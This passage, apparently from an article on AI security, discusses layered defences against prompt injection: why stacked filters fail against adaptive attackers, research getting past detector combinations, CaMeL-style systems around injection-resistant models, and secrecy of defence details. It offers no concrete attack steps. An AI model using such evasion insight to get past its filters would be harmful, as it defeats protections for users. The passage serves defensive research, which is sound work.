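If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss, so the share that gets past both can be much higher. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors and conclude that adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem, though they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Shi and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of protection, with a system such as CaMeL around a model trained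 to resist injections. The model's training can then help where no policy applies, and the system's policies still hold if an injection gets past that training.

Rando and colleagues object that companies often keep the details of their layers secret, which prevents outsiders from running adaptive tests. Secrecy may stop some attackers for a while, but customers then have to rely on the companies' own figures.
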